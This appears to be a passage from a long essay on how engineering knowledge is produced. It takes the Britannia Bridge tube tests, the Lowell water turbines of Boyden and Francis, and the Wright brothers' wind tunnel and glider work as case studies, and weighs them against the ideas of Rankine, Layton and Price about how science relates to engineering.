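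Clark used two rules to scale the results up to full size. If every dimension of a tube is multiplied by n, its strength is multiplied by n² and its weight by n³. A tube six times the size of the model would be 36 times as strong and 216 times as heavy. Enlarged in this way, the final model could have carried about 2,500 tons at the centre in addition to its own weight, and the first version only about 800.

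The n² rule holds only if the plates fail at the same stress in both sizes. Clark doubted this for thin plates. He thought doubling a tube's dimensions would make its top eight times as strong against buckling, not four. Hodgkinson's results favour the n² rule. His thin-plated tube 24 inches deep carried 16 times as much as a similar one 6 inches deep, exactly as the rule predicts.

The railway used the same design for a shorter bridge at Conway. In January 1848 the engineers tested the first full-sized tube there under load before lifting it into place, and Fairbairn reported that it behaved as they expected from the model. He resigned that May in a dispute over his position and published his own history of the project, so the two main accounts come from opposing sides. The Britannia Bridge opened without chains in 1850.

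### What the project left behind

Nathan Rosenberg kept finding references to the Britannia Bridge in writings on cranes and ships, and could not tell what those fields had taken from it. He asked Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who had turned to history, and in 1978 they published *The Britannia Bridge: The Generation and Diffusion of Technological Knowledge*. In *What Engineers Know*, an interview in Invention & Technology, Vincenti explains that those fields had borrowed knowledge of how thin-walled structures buckle. A ship's hull bends like a box beam as it passes over waves, and designers of metal aircraft later faced the same problem. The bridge itself was "in a sense a failure", because it used too much material and was hard to ventilate, and engineers built only a few more like it. The hollow girder was more successful. Fairbairn patented it in 1846, and Pole quotes his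 statement that by 1870 he had designed and built nearly a thousand bridges.

Corn (2026), in *Walter G. Vincenti*, writes that Vincenti saw this as engineering knowledge, quite different from what scientific research produces. In the interview Vincenti goes further, saying that it was "not based on any theoretical knowledge". That is too strong. Nobody had a theory of plate buckling, but Hodgkinson needed beam theory to turn breaking loads into stresses. Because the theory had led him to expect a constant f, he noticed that it varied. He also drew on his own earlier research on the bending and failure of long pillars.

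Hodgkinson's results are a good example of engineering science. They relate a plate's proportions to the stress it can withstand, but they do not explain why plates buckle, which designers did not need to know. Aerodynamics later became another engineering science.

### Rankine's third kind of knowledge

William Rankine, who had just taken up the chair of civil engineering at Glasgow, gave this sort of work a place in the university. In December 1855 he gave a lecture on the "harmony of theory and practice" in mechanics, which he reprinted in his *Manual*. In it he blamed the ancient Greeks for the belief that reason and experience reveal different laws of nature. He thought the belief still did harm, because British engineers too often made up for poor design with "clumsy massiveness".

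Rankine divided mechanical knowledge into three kinds. Purely scientific knowledge aims at truth. Purely practical knowledge comes from experience, and lets an engineer judge materials, direct workmen and copy existing structures. The third kind, between these two, is knowledge of how to apply scientific principles to practical purposes. An engineer who has it can design something with no precedent, calculate the greatest strength or efficiency it could have, and find out why it falls short of that. The engineer can also tell whether a customary rule rests on reason, habit or error. Rankine added that a scientist deciding what to think can wait for better evidence, while an engineer deciding what to do has to act on the best approximation available.

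In a 1982 article that takes its title from the lecture, the historian David Channell argues that Rankine's engineering science was a third kind of knowledge that connected theory and practice but could not be reduced to either. The lecture alone is weak evidence that engineers thought this way, because Rankine had a new and contested subject to defend, and Marsden (2013), in *Ranking Rankine*, finds that scientists and engineers repeatedly judged him a marginal figure. The bridge is better evidence, since Hodgkinson and Fairbairn had produced knowledge of this kind about ten years earlier and had no university programme to promote.

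A sceptic could reply that all this is only applied mechanics. Rankine gives this view some support, since he called his book *Applied Mechanics* and said that theoretical and practical mechanics share the same principles and differ only in their purposes. The formula σbh²/6 follows from the balance of forces and the proportionality of stress and stretch, and no bridge test could have disproved either.

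But designers cannot deduce everything they need from those principles. Mechanics does not determine the factor of safety, which depends on how far they trust their materials and how much harm a collapse would do. Stephenson also could not get f from the principles when he needed it. In 1891 the Cambridge mathematician George Bryan used the theory of elasticity to derive the stress at which a flat plate starts to buckle. For the top of Hodgkinson's large tube with 0.272-inch plates, his formula gives about 13 tons per square inch, close to the 14.47 at which the tube failed. For the large tube with 0.124-inch plates, it gives about 3, but that tube did not fail until 7.74. A tube can carry more load after its top plate starts to buckle because the sides hold the plate's edges straight, and those edges can still bear load. In the 1930s, aircraft engineers worked out a practical way to calculate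 this extra strength.

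## Water turbines, and science and engineering as separate communities

Hodgkinson could start from a sound theory of beams. The engineers who began building water turbines in Lowell, Massachusetts, at about the same time had much less theory to work from, because nobody could calculate in detail how water moves through a spinning wheel. Even so, within a few years their turbines converted about four-fifths of the water's power into useful work. The historian Edwin Layton, who later wrote about these turbines, argued that science and engineering became separate communities in nineteenth-century America, alike in their methods but opposed in what they valued most.

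### Boyden's wheels

Lowell's cotton mills ran on the Merrimack River, which falls about 35 feet there. The company that controlled the water granted it to the mills in fixed quantities, so a mill with a better wheel got more work from its share. Until 1844 the best mills used breast wheels, wooden wheels up to 30 feet across that turned under the weight of the water in their buckets.

The French engineer Benoît Fourneyron built his first turbine in 1827. In 1843 Ellwood Morris, an engineer in Pennsylvania, published a translation of French turbine tests in the *Journal of the Franklin Institute*, along with tests of two turbines he had built. A year later Uriah Boyden designed a turbine for the Appleton Company in Lowell.

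A turbine takes in water all the way round at once. In the Fourneyron type, water comes down a pipe into the centre and flows outwards between fixed guides, which set it whirling. It then enters a ring of curved blades, called buckets, which surrounds the guides and turns on a vertical shaft. The water enters with about the same sideways speed as the buckets, so it doesn't strike them hard. The buckets curve backwards and throw the water out against the direction of rotation, which pushes the wheel forwards. Horton (1906), in *Turbine Water-Wheel Tests and Power Tables*, gives the designers' maxim that water should enter without shock and leave without velocity, since any speed left in it is wasted energy.

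Boyden added a "diffuser" to recover some of that waste. It was a pair of fixed discs around the wheel, and the passage between them widened to four times its original area. The water slowed to a quarter of its speed, so its kinetic energy, which depends on the square of the speed, fell to a sixteenth. This lowered the pressure at the wheel's outlet, as if the river had a slightly greater fall.

The Appleton Company's 1846 contract with Boyden for three turbines gave him $1,200 if they delivered 78 per cent of the water's power, and $400 for every percentage point above that. They delivered 88 per cent, and the company paid him $5,200.

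### Measuring a turbine

James B. Francis, the chief engineer of the Lowell companies, did the calculations for that test. In 1849 the companies bought the rights to Boyden's improvements, and Francis took over the design of their turbines. His *Lowell Hydraulic Experiments*, first published in 1855, describes 92 trials of a turbine he designed for the Tremont Mills. The turbine was a little over 8 feet across, with 33 guides and 44 buckets.

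He measured the turbine's power with a Prony brake. Wooden blocks gripped an iron pulley on the shaft, and a weight on a lever kept friction from dragging the blocks round with the pulley. A piston in a cylinder of water damped the jolts. Multiplying the weight by the effective length of the lever gives the turning force, and multiplying that by the speed of rotation gives the power.

To measure the flow, he sent the water over a weir, a barrier with a sharp level edge, and measured its depth above the edge. By Torricelli's theorem, water at depth y below the surface flows out at a speed of √(2gy), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Adding up the flow from the surface down to the edge, at depth h, gives (2/3)√(2g) × lh^(3/2) for a weir of length l, or about 5.35lh^(3/2) in feet and seconds. The real flow is smaller because the stream contracts as it passes the edge. Francis found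 that

Q = 3.33(l − 0.1nh)h^(3/2)

where Q is the flow in cubic feet per second and n is the number of ends at which the stream contracts. The power 3/2 comes from the theory. The 3.33, which is 62 per cent of the theoretical value, comes from trials in 1852 in which he measured the discharge directly. He could also check the power without knowing the flow at all, by sending the same stream over weirs of different lengths and comparing the depths.

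Francis measured the depth with Boyden's hook gauge. The observer raised a submerged hook until its point began to distort the reflection on the surface, then lowered it until the distortion just disappeared. This made differences of a thousandth of a foot easy to see. A separate observer with a watch took each reading, so that Francis could match the readings afterwards.

In the best trial, 138.19 cubic feet of water a second fell 12.903 feet. At 62.375 pounds per cubic foot, the water supplied about 111,200 foot-pounds a second. The brake held 1,524.67 pounds, and its lever was long enough to trace a circle 68.03 feet in circumference. At 0.851 turns a second, the wheel delivered about 88,300 foot-pounds a second, or 160 horsepower, which is an efficiency of 79.4 per cent.

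| Wheel | Year | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Better cheap cast-iron wheels | 1850s | nearly 60% |
| Morris's better turbine | 1843 | 75% |
| Boyden's first Appleton turbine | 1844 | 78% |
| Boyden's later Appleton turbines | 1846 | 88% |
| Francis's inward-flow wheel, Boott Mills | 1849 | nearly 80% |
| Francis's Tremont turbine | 1851 | 79% |

Francis left the diffuser off the Tremont turbine to save money, but that explains only about three points of its shortfall against Boyden's best.

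### Theory, test and rule

Francis took his dimensions from Boyden's successful wheels. Boyden gave him drawings and some test results but "but little theoretical information", so Francis compared the designs and extracted four rules:

- The narrowest gaps between the buckets should add up to the wheel's diameter.
- The outlets should be a tenth of the diameter in height.
- The ring of buckets should be four times as wide as the narrowest gap between them.
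- The narrowest gaps between the guides should add up to the wheel's inner diameter.

None of these rules follows from mechanics, but with one measurement they let Francis calculate the size of a new turbine. For a diameter D, the first two rules give a total outlet area of D × 0.1D, or 0.1D². In theory, water falling a height h reaches a speed of √(2gh). In the Tremont trial, it passed the outlets at 0.624 of that speed, or about 5√h. The flow is therefore 0.5D²√h. If the wheel is 75 per cent efficient, its horsepower is 0.0425D²h^(3/2). A mill owner who knew his fall and the power he needed could read the diameter from a table. Francis recommended the rules for falls of 5 to 40 feet, and warned that they were only guides until someone understood turbines better.

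The trials also showed that the wheel was most efficient when its inner edge moved at 63 per cent of √(2gh), though speeds between 50 and 70 per cent lowered efficiency by only about two percentage points. Mills often ran turbines with the gate partly closed, which lowered the best speed, so Francis recommended 56 per cent. Partly closing the gate also wasted water, with the best efficiency falling to 66 per cent at half open and 46 per cent at a quarter open.

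Theory was most useful for suggesting things to try. Calculations from the conservation of energy predicted that the diffuser would raise efficiency by about five percentage points, and tests showed about three. Francis also calculated the path of the water through the wheel by assuming that all the water at a given distance from the shaft moves in the same way. The calculated path had an abrupt bend near the outlet, but a vane placed in the real stream showed no such bend. He still thought the method good enough to suggest a new design, in which the water flows inwards from guides around the outside. He wrote that the published results of mathematicians who had studied turbines had given engineers "but little aid".

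The inward-flow wheel outlasted Boyden's design. Samuel Howd had patented a cheap version in 1838, and Francis redesigned it with much greater precision. Horton reports that Boyden's turbines were expensive, performed badly with the gate partly closed and clogged easily, and migrating eels are said to have stopped the first ones at Fall River. Later American makers kept the inward flow, extended the buckets downwards and improved each part by trial in a testing flume at Holyoke, Massachusetts, while European makers used mathematical theory to design each turbine for its site. The American method had a drawback. Horton thought the wheels probably worked best at falls of 14 to 17 feet, the range in which their makers had tested them.

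### Layton's mirror-image twins

Francis ran controlled experiments, used mathematics and published his data, yet he judged all of it by whether it helped him build a good wheel. In "Mirror-Image Twins", his 1971 paper on science and technology in nineteenth-century America, Layton argued that the engineering profession as a whole had adopted the methods and institutions of science but reversed its order of values. Physicists gave the most prestige to mathematical theorists and the least to people who worked on instruments or applications, while engineers ranked successful designers and builders highest and mere theorists lowest. Layton thought the rankings differed because scientists aim to know things and engineers aim to do things.

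His evidence for the similarity is mainly institutional. In 1800 American mechanics learned by apprenticeship and passed on most of what they knew by word of mouth. By 1900 engineers had college courses, professional societies and journals modelled on those of science. His evidence for the difference includes the content of engineering theory, which deals with idealised beams and heat engines, while physics deals with matter and forces in general. Rankine had placed this engineering knowledge between theory and practice.

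In "Technology as Knowledge" (1974), Layton turned from the two communities to their knowledge. As *A Neglected Topic* explains, someone who holds the applied-science view can accept that engineers add empirical details to scientific theories but still deny that engineers have a separate kind of knowledge. Layton answered that technological knowledge is organised around design, the fitting of means to a chosen end. According to *Empirical Studies*, he called design the "common denominator" of this knowledge and quoted the philosopher Alexandre Koyré, who described technology as a system of thought that science influences only indirectly. Koyré added that engineers must transform scientific knowledge before they can use it. Francis did this when he combined Torricelli's theorem with a measured coefficient and four rules of proportion to get a formula for diameter.

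The Lowell case supports Layton's claim about methods more clearly than his claim about values. Boyden's contract shows what a mill would pay for, but not whom other engineers admired. Better evidence of prestige would be who received medals, led the societies and got the best posts. Layton's claim about values would be weakened if engineering societies had regularly honoured theorists above builders, or if scientists had ranked instrument makers alongside theorists. It is also hard to extend beyond the nineteenth century. Physicists have won Nobel Prizes for the cloud chamber, the cyclotron and the bubble chamber, and after the Second World War many American engineering schools came to reward mathematical research more than design.

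Invention & Technology's *Shot Talk* (1992) recalls that historians of technology abandoned the applied-science view within a few years of the 1971 paper. When the societies for the history of science and the history of technology met jointly in 1991, many attendees wondered whether the two subjects should be separate at all, though most decided that they should. A volume from the National Academies Press takes a position close to Layton's, treating science and engineering as cultures that share a language but judge significance by different values. It adds that no adequate general theory explains how the two are related, and recommends returning to case studies.

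### Price counts the references

In *Is Technology Historically Independent of Science* (1965), Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science at Yale, had looked for the separation in the references of published papers, which show what earlier work an author was building on. In a fast-moving science, most papers build on others only a few years old. Price called this leading edge the research front. On a scale of how quickly researchers build on one another's work, he put particle physics and molecular biology near the top and the classification of species near the bottom. The scale applies to any subject, and he suspected that Assyriology might be near the top too.

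Price found that new science grows mainly out of recent science, and new technology out of recent technology. Direct links between the two research fronts are rare. In his account, engineers still rely on science, but they get it mainly from their education, after teachers and textbook writers have sorted and condensed it, so they use the science of a generation earlier. Scientists likewise use the technology they grew up with. Price allowed for exceptions when a field was in upheaval.

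Francis's sources fit this surprisingly well. For basic science he used Torricelli's theorem, which was two centuries old, along with a hydraulics textbook, a chemistry treatise and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The recent work he discussed was by others who had measured flow over weirs, mostly French engineers.

Price also remarked that scientists want to write but not to read, while technologists want to read but not to write. He explained the reason more fully in *Society's Needs in Scientific and Technical Information* (1974), where he wrote that scientists follow a "paradoxical law of claiming private property by open publication". A discovery counts as theirs only once they publish it, and other scientists then check it and build on it. A company profits from an invention by keeping it secret, or by patenting it and charging for licences. This protects the company's income, but it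 loses much of the help that outsiders could give.

Boyden and Francis were both engineers working on the same machines at Lowell, but they had different incentives to publish. Boyden lived by selling designs and patent rights, and in 1855 Francis was still hoping that Boyden would find time to publish his "vast number of valuable experiments". Francis worked for companies that had already bought those rights and were willing to pay for experiments, and he published his results in detail. Their incentives explain this difference better than membership of a community does.

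### What the references miss

Price's explanation weakens his own evidence. If technologists avoid writing, their papers are a poor record of what they know and where they learned it. Boyden's drawings shaped every turbine Francis designed, but an engineer who copied a drawing had no paper to cite.

Much of the knowledge engineers use is hard to put into words. Ferguson (1977) disputes the view that technology is applied science, arguing in *The Mind's Eye* that designers settle the form and dimensions of many objects by thinking in pictures. This supports Price's conclusion that technology has its own sources, but it also casts doubt on his method, because visual knowledge can pass between a laboratory and a workshop without being cited.

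The two communities also share members. Francis belonged to the American Society of Civil Engineers and was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Price himself is another example. The Society for the History of Technology's *Derek J. de Solla Price* records that as a young man he did wartime research on the optics of molten metals, earned a doctorate in physics and patented an instrument for measuring high temperatures. Someone who works in both communities can use a new result from one in the other within a day, without waiting for it to appear in a textbook.

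Price's 1965 thesis fits some fields badly. In drugs, semiconductors and biotechnology, the same researchers often publish papers and file patents, and studies of patents that cite scientific papers find many direct links. Even in the 1840s, engineers sometimes published quickly and to good effect. Morris's translation and test results appeared in a journal in 1843, and Boyden's first turbine followed within about a year. By 1974 Price distinguished "High Technologies", which depend on a large and growing input of scientific knowledge, from older ones that depend on materials, energy and labour. His 1965 thesis fits the older technologies best.

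In a Research Policy paper published in 1984, a few months after his death, Price argued that new instruments and laboratory techniques, which he called "instrumentalities", often drive both science and technology. They need not come from theory. Many come from skilled experimenters whose names few people remember, and whom Price praised in a 1983 lecture for having "brains in their fingertips". One such instrument, Alessandro Volta's battery of 1800, allowed chemists to isolate new elements and also made electroplating and the electric telegraph possible, and neither science nor technology had to wait for the other's theory.

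This revision keeps the two literatures largely separate but adds a direct connection through instruments. A count of references would mostly miss that connection, since people can buy or copy an instrument without citing its maker. The revision also fits Lowell better than the 1965 version does. Boyden's hook gauge helped Francis test turbines and establish a general formula for flow over weirs. The diffuser revived interest in the widening tube that Giovanni Battista Venturi had studied, and when Francis tested such tubes under water, he obtained a considerably greater flow than earlier experimenters had. The turbine eventually became an instrument too, and Horton compiled his tables mainly for the US Geological Survey, which was using mill turbines to measure the flow of rivers.

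## The Wright brothers' systematic testing and its rivals

Francis could take his dimensions from turbines that already worked, but in 1900 there was no working aeroplane to copy. A few people had glided and steam-driven models had flown, but no machine had carried a person under power and under control. Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, built one that did by the end of 1903. Their main American rival, Samuel Langley, had been testing for longer than they had, so their success does not seem to be simply a victory for testing over theory.

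### What theory offered in 1900

Newton had treated a fluid as a stream of separate particles. If a flat plate meets the stream at an angle α, the number of particles that hit it is sin α times the number that would hit it face-on. Each particle also pushes less hard, by the same factor, so the force is sin²α times the face-on force. At 3°, a typical angle for a wing, sin α is 0.052 and its square is 0.0027. A law linear in the sine therefore gives 19 times as much lift as Newton's. The sine-squared law fails because air flows around the plate instead of striking it as separate particles, and low pressure above a wing provides much of the lift.

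George Cayley, the English squire who designed a fixed-wing glider in 1804, wrote in an 1809 paper that the sine-squared law was "of no use in this case". He cited French experiments in which the force at small angles was closer to the sine than to its square. NASA's *The Achievement of Flight* (2023) reprints the paper, yet lists the law among the theories that helped him. Experimenters could have known from 1809 that the law was wrong for wings. Leonhard Euler's equations of fluid flow were much better, but a usable theory of lift, based on the circulation of air around a wing, came only later.

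Designers relied on measurements instead. The best known came from Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who made about 2,000 glides before a fatal crash in 1896. He had published a table of the pressure on a curved wing at different angles. At 3°, the table gave 0.545 of the pressure on a plate facing the wind, ten times the linear figure and 200 times Newton's.

John D. Anderson (2015) writes in *Applied Aerodynamics Comes of Age* that in 1896 some people expected powered flight soon, while others thought it physically impossible. Lord Kelvin wrote that year that he had no faith in any aerial navigation except ballooning. In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a flying machine big enough for a person would be too heavy for its wings, because doubling every dimension multiplies the wing area by four but the weight by eight. Clark had used the same rule for the weight of the Britannia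 Bridge's tubes. The argument is sound for exact enlargements flown at the same speed. But a designer can change the proportions, build a lighter frame, or gain lift by flying faster, since lift rises with the square of the speed.

### Control before power

In 1899 Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian Institution, which Langley ran, to ask what he should read. *Dayton Aviation* lists the works the Smithsonian sent or recommended, including writings by Lilienthal, Langley and Octave Chanute. Chanute was a retired railway engineer who had built gliders and now corresponded with experimenters in many countries.

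Wilbur set out the brothers' plan in a 1901 address to engineers in Chicago, *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901). He divided the problem into wings, power, and balancing and steering, and thought others had partly solved the first two. Nobody could yet balance a machine in the air, and nobody had practised enough to learn, since Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years. The brothers planned to fly a glider on a rope in a steady wind, like a kite with a man on board, so they could practise for hours at a time.

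Lilienthal had steered by swinging his body, which works less well as the machine gets bigger. The Wrights wanted the pilot to steer with the force of the air instead. Wires twisted the wings so that one end met the air at a larger angle and lifted more than the other, and a movable surface in front controlled the pitch. Chanute and Langley wanted an aircraft that would right itself, but the Wrights deliberately built one that would not and relied on the pilot to balance it, as a cyclist balances a bicycle.

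Their first glider, in 1900, had 165 square feet of wing. By Lilienthal's table, it should have carried a man at an angle of 3° in a 21-mile-per-hour wind, but at Kitty Hawk, on the North Carolina coast, it needed nearly 20° in a 25-mile-per-hour wind. The brothers glided for about two minutes in total that year. For 1901 they enlarged the wings to 308 square feet and deepened the curve until the height of the arch was a twelfth of the distance from front to back, the ratio Lilienthal had used.

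The new glider was hard to control. The brothers had expected the centre of pressure, the point where the lift effectively acts, to keep moving forward as the wing's angle to the wind decreased. To test this, they removed the upper wing and flew it as a kite. In a light wind the wing flew at a large angle and its front edge pulled up. In a strong wind it flew at a small angle and the front edge pulled down, so the centre of pressure had moved backward. They flattened the curve of the wings by bracing the ribs, and the glider again responded well to the controls.

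### The missing lift

The glider also lifted much less than they had calculated. The Wrights used the equation

L = k S V² C

where L is the lift in pounds, S the wing area in square feet, V the air speed in miles per hour, and C the lift as a fraction of the force on a face-on plate of the same area. The constant k is the pressure on one square foot of that plate at one mile per hour. Engineers used 0.005 and called it Smeaton's coefficient. As the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Smeaton's Coefficient* explains, others had derived the number from a paper on mills that John Smeaton, the steam engine builder, published in 1759.

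For the 1901 glider at 3° in a 17-mile-per-hour wind, the equation gives a lift of 0.005 × 308 × 17² × 0.545, or 243 pounds, enough to carry the glider and pilot, who together weighed 240. In the air, the glider could not hold up even its own 100 pounds at that angle, and Wilbur put its lift at "scarcely one-third" of the calculated amount. The cloth might have been leaking air, so the brothers made two small surfaces, sealed one, and found no difference in lift between them.

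They then looked again at k. Wilbur's letter of 6 October 1901, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, reports that Langley's experiments gave values about 66 per cent of Smeaton's, and that the US Weather Bureau and the English experimenter W. H. Dines had found much the same. Wilbur adopted 0.0033, close to NASA's modern value of 0.00326. This correction lowers the predicted lift by 34 per cent, to 160 pounds (0.0033 × 308 × 17² × 0.545), which is still about twice what the glider produced.

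| Assumption | k | C at 3° | Lift of the 1901 glider (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's sine-squared law | 0.005 | 0.0027 | 1.2 |
| Law linear in the sine | 0.005 | 0.052 | 23 |
| Lilienthal's table | 0.005 | 0.545 | 243 |
| Lilienthal's table, corrected k | 0.0033 | 0.545 | 160 |
| C reduced as Wilbur proposed in his address | 0.0033 | 0.363 | 107 |
| Observed | – | – | about 80 |

### A bicycle wheel and a wooden box

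The brothers needed to test Lilienthal's table separately from k. Wilbur described a way to do this in an earlier letter, also titled *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (26 September 1901). He would mount a curved surface and a flat plate on a horizontal bicycle wheel, with the plate face-on to the wind and two-thirds the size of the curved surface. By Lilienthal's table, the two should balance when the curved surface was at 5°. Because the same wind strikes both surfaces, k and the wind speed cancel out of the ratio between the forces.

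The wind was too unsteady, so the brothers fixed the wheel to the front of a bicycle and rode it in near-calm air. The curve balanced the plate at 18° instead of the predicted 5°. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission writes that the test pointed to an error either in Lilienthal's work or in Smeaton's coefficient. But the coefficient could not have caused the mismatch, since it affects both surfaces equally.

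The wheel was too crude for small angles. The brothers next put a vane in a trough and blew air over it with a fan, and then built a wind tunnel about six feet long in the back room of their shop. A balance inside the tunnel again compared a model wing with face-on plates in the same wind. The model's lift pushed sideways and swung the arms that held the plates. At an angle θ, the drag D on the plates pushed back with a turning effect proportional to D sin θ. The arms stopped when this equaled the turning effect of the lift, so sin θ was the lift as a fraction of D. An observer could get C from the angle on a protractor without knowing the wind speed or k. A second balance compared a wing's drag with its lift.

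From September to December 1901, as NASA's Tom Benson explains, the brothers changed one feature at a time and compared each pair of models, a method called parameter variation. They varied the depth of the wing's curve, the position of its highest point, the ratio of length to width, the wing tips and the gap between two wings. Most accounts say they tried about 200 shapes in preliminary tests, but the accounts differ on how many they then measured systematically. The Commission gives 38, and *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel* gives 57. The brothers' own articles, reprinted in *The Early History of the Airplane* (Wright and Wright, 2008), give nearly 50, at angles from 0° to 45° in steps of 2.5°.

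One result, that a square plate was under more pressure at 30° than at 45°, contradicted all earlier measurements. The brothers reasoned that, if this was true, a weather vane with two plates set at 80° to each other should not stay pointed into the wind. If it turned slightly, to put one plate at 39° and the other at 41°, the greater pressure on the plate at 39° would push the vane further round, until the plates stood at about 30° and 50°. They built the vane, and it turned as they had predicted.

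### Was Lilienthal's table to blame?

Accounts of the missing lift often blame Lilienthal. *The Achievement of Flight* says that the brothers built the tunnel to find out what was wrong with his data. In the printed version of his Chicago address, Wilbur wrote that Lilienthal's 0.545 was nearly 50 per cent above what the brothers had measured. He also blamed an anemometer that read too high, and interference between the upper and lower wings. (The anemometer's error is not a further correction to the table above, because Wilbur chose 0.0033 to suit the speeds the instrument showed.)

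Wilbur's letters show how quickly he changed his mind. On 6 October, after the bicycle test, he was "absolutely certain" that Lilienthal's table was very seriously in error. On 16 October, with the first tunnel results, he told Chanute that Lilienthal was "very much nearer the truth" than the brothers had thought. The table was for a wing curved like a regular arc, but the brothers had put most of their glider's curve near the front edge. In the tunnel, a surface curved that way produced about 66 per cent of a regular arc's lift at 5°. Wilbur found that this surface's figures, used with a coefficient of 0.0033, matched the Kitty Hawk results very well.

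A critical blog, Truth in Aviation History's *The WRight Perspective* (2018), blames the gliders' proportions and curvature. Each wing of the 1901 glider was only about three times as long as it was wide, and air spilling around the ends of such a stubby wing reduces its lift. The blog argues that Smeaton's coefficient cannot have been the problem, because the 1902 glider flew well with nearly the same wing area. It is right that a wrong coefficient can't make a glider fly badly, but one can make a designer expect too much, and the brothers were originally puzzled by the gap between their calculations and their glider's performance.

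It is also unclear whether Lilienthal's ratios already contained the old coefficient. In *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* (September 1901), Chanute applied the equation with k = 0.005 to a glide that Lilienthal had reported and got 241 pounds, fairly close to the 220 the glider carried. Wilbur found the reported glide incredible. But if Lilienthal had used 0.005 to turn measured forces into ratios, multiplying those ratios by 0.005 would give the right force for his wings, and the shape of the Wrights' wings would explain more of their shortfall. Truth in Aviation History (2021) argues that he did not use the coefficient and instead compared two measured forces. On either reading, the table was a reasonable guide to Lilienthal's wings, but the Wrights' wings had a different shape.

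### A glider and a propeller

Based on the tunnel data, the brothers gave their 1902 glider long, narrow wings with a shallow curve. They also solved a steering problem. When they twisted the wings, the side with the larger angle had more drag as well as more lift. That side could slow down so much that it dropped, and the glider turned the wrong way. A fixed vertical tail made this worse, so they made the tail movable and linked it to the wing-twisting wires. They flew nearly 1,000 glides that September and October, some of more than 600 feet.

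The Wrights had hoped to get a theory of propellers from marine engineers, but found only rules of thumb. They couldn't run a long series of experiments, like those American researchers later ran on propellers, so they worked out a theory themselves. They reasoned that a propeller is a wing that travels in a spiral. Each section of the blade moves forward with the aeroplane and sideways as the shaft turns, and the two motions together determine the speed and angle at which it meets the air. Given these, a designer can look up the lift and drag of a wing with the same shape. The forward part of the combined force is thrust, and the part that resists rotation determines how much power the engine must supply. The calculation is difficult because the propeller also sets the air moving, which changes the speed and angle. The brothers argued for several months before they worked this out.

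Their first propellers, "built entirely from calculation", turned 66 per cent of the power they received into useful work, about a third more than Langley or the inventor Hiram Maxim had achieved. The calculation showed how much power the aeroplane needed, and the brothers stopped developing their engine once it gave 12 horsepower. They had allowed for a 5 per cent loss of power in transmission, but Chanute warned them that machinery usually lost about 20 per cent. They tested this by hanging a drive chain over a sprocket with bags of sand on each side and measuring how much extra weight it took to move the chain. The loss was about 5 per cent. On 17 December 1903 they made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds and covering 852 feet.

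### Langley's tests

Langley was an astronomer and one of the most prominent scientists in the United States. In the late 1880s he began measuring the forces on plates and propellers by whirling them on a long arm. He concluded that a flying machine needs less power the faster it goes. This is true up to a point, because a faster wing can carry the same weight at a smaller angle, which reduces the backward pressure on it. But friction and the drag of the body rise with speed and eventually outweigh the saving. Kelvin and Lord Rayleigh condemned "Langley's law", and *The Achievement of Flight* says that it held only at the speeds he had tested, up to about 20 metres per second.

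The Wrights thought Langley's measurements at small angles were so scattered that many of his conclusions were "little better than guesswork". But his figure for the pressure on a face-on plate was good, and it helped them correct k. After Langley's death, Wilbur wrote that the brothers had rarely followed his lead but had always found his writings useful. He added that knowing the head of the Smithsonian believed in human flight had encouraged them.

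Langley then built models, and in May 1896 a steam-driven one that weighed 30 pounds and had wings more than 13 feet across flew over half a mile. He later flew a petrol-driven model and built a piloted version, the Great Aerodrome, about four times as large in each dimension. By Clark's rules, an exact enlargement on that scale would be 64 times as heavy but only 16 times as strong. Langley's team could strengthen or lighten individual parts, but a successful model was weak evidence that the full-sized frame would hold.

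The Great Aerodrome had a 52-horsepower engine, over four times as powerful as the Wrights'. Langley launched it from a houseboat on the Potomac River on 7 October 1903, with his chief engineer, Charles Manly, on board. According to Monash University, it caught on the launching mechanism and fell into the river. On 8 December it collapsed in midair. Manly was unhurt in both crashes.

| Problem | The Wrights | Langley |
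|---|---|---|
| Lift | Wind tunnel and full-sized gliders | Whirling arm and models |
| Propulsion | Propellers calculated from tunnel data | Propeller tests and a powerful engine |
| Balance and steering | Kites, then gliders with a pilot | Models that balanced themselves |
| Full-sized machine in the air | Three years of gliding before adding an engine | First flown with engine and pilot in October 1903 |

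Langley put most of his effort into lift and power, while the Wrights started with control. Langley's models had nobody on board, so no pilot could learn from them how to recover from a gust. The Wrights tested control on full-sized machines, where a mistake usually meant a broken glider or a wasted summer. "Testing versus theory" describes this difference poorly, because Langley had been experimenting for over a decade before the Wrights built a glider, and it was the Wrights who worked out a theory of propellers.

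The Wrights misjudged some problems at first. Wilbur told the Chicago engineers that designers already knew how to build wings, but he had to spend the autumn working out how to build them. The brothers had discovered the poor lift early, though, by flying gliders, and could study it separately. Langley's first full-sized flight tested the launcher, the frame, the engine and an untrained pilot all at once, so it was hard to tell what had failed. He blamed the launcher, while others blamed weak wings. Glenn Curtiss got the Aerodrome into the air in 1914, but he had changed it so much that his flights are poor evidence about the original. Langley may have had some bad luck with the launches, but even after a clean launch, Manly would have been flying for the first time, in a machine that nobody had learned to control.

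### Science, engineering or invention

*The Achievement of Flight* calls the Wrights engineers, not scientists, and calls Langley a scientist who could not turn what he knew into a working machine. In his dissertation, *Wright brothers and the world's first airplane* (Jakab, 1989), the historian Peter Jakab also argues that the brothers took a strictly engineering approach, not a theoretical one, and stresses their experience with bicycles and their ability to picture mechanical solutions. In a later book, which Anderson quotes, he says they had "a definable method" that led them to the secrets of flight. Anderson treats their aerodynamics as an important part of a larger work of invention, and says that applied aerodynamics came of age with it. The design researchers Koskela and Kroll use the Wrights to show how designers reason their way to new ideas, which they distinguish from how scientists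 reason.

Jakab's description fits the brothers' aims better than their work as a whole. They stopped improving the engine once it was good enough to fly, and never tried to explain why a curved surface lifts more than a flat one. But they also predicted how an odd weather vane would behave in order to check a surprising measurement, and they designed propellers from a theory because trial and error wasn't practical for them. Their tables of lift and drag are engineering science, like Hodgkinson's figures for iron plates.

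The brothers were slow to publish their laboratory results. In their 1908 account they wrote that these results "alone made an early solution of the flying problem possible", and that they expected to prepare them for publication once their business needed less of their attention.

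## Wing theory in Cambridge and Göttingen

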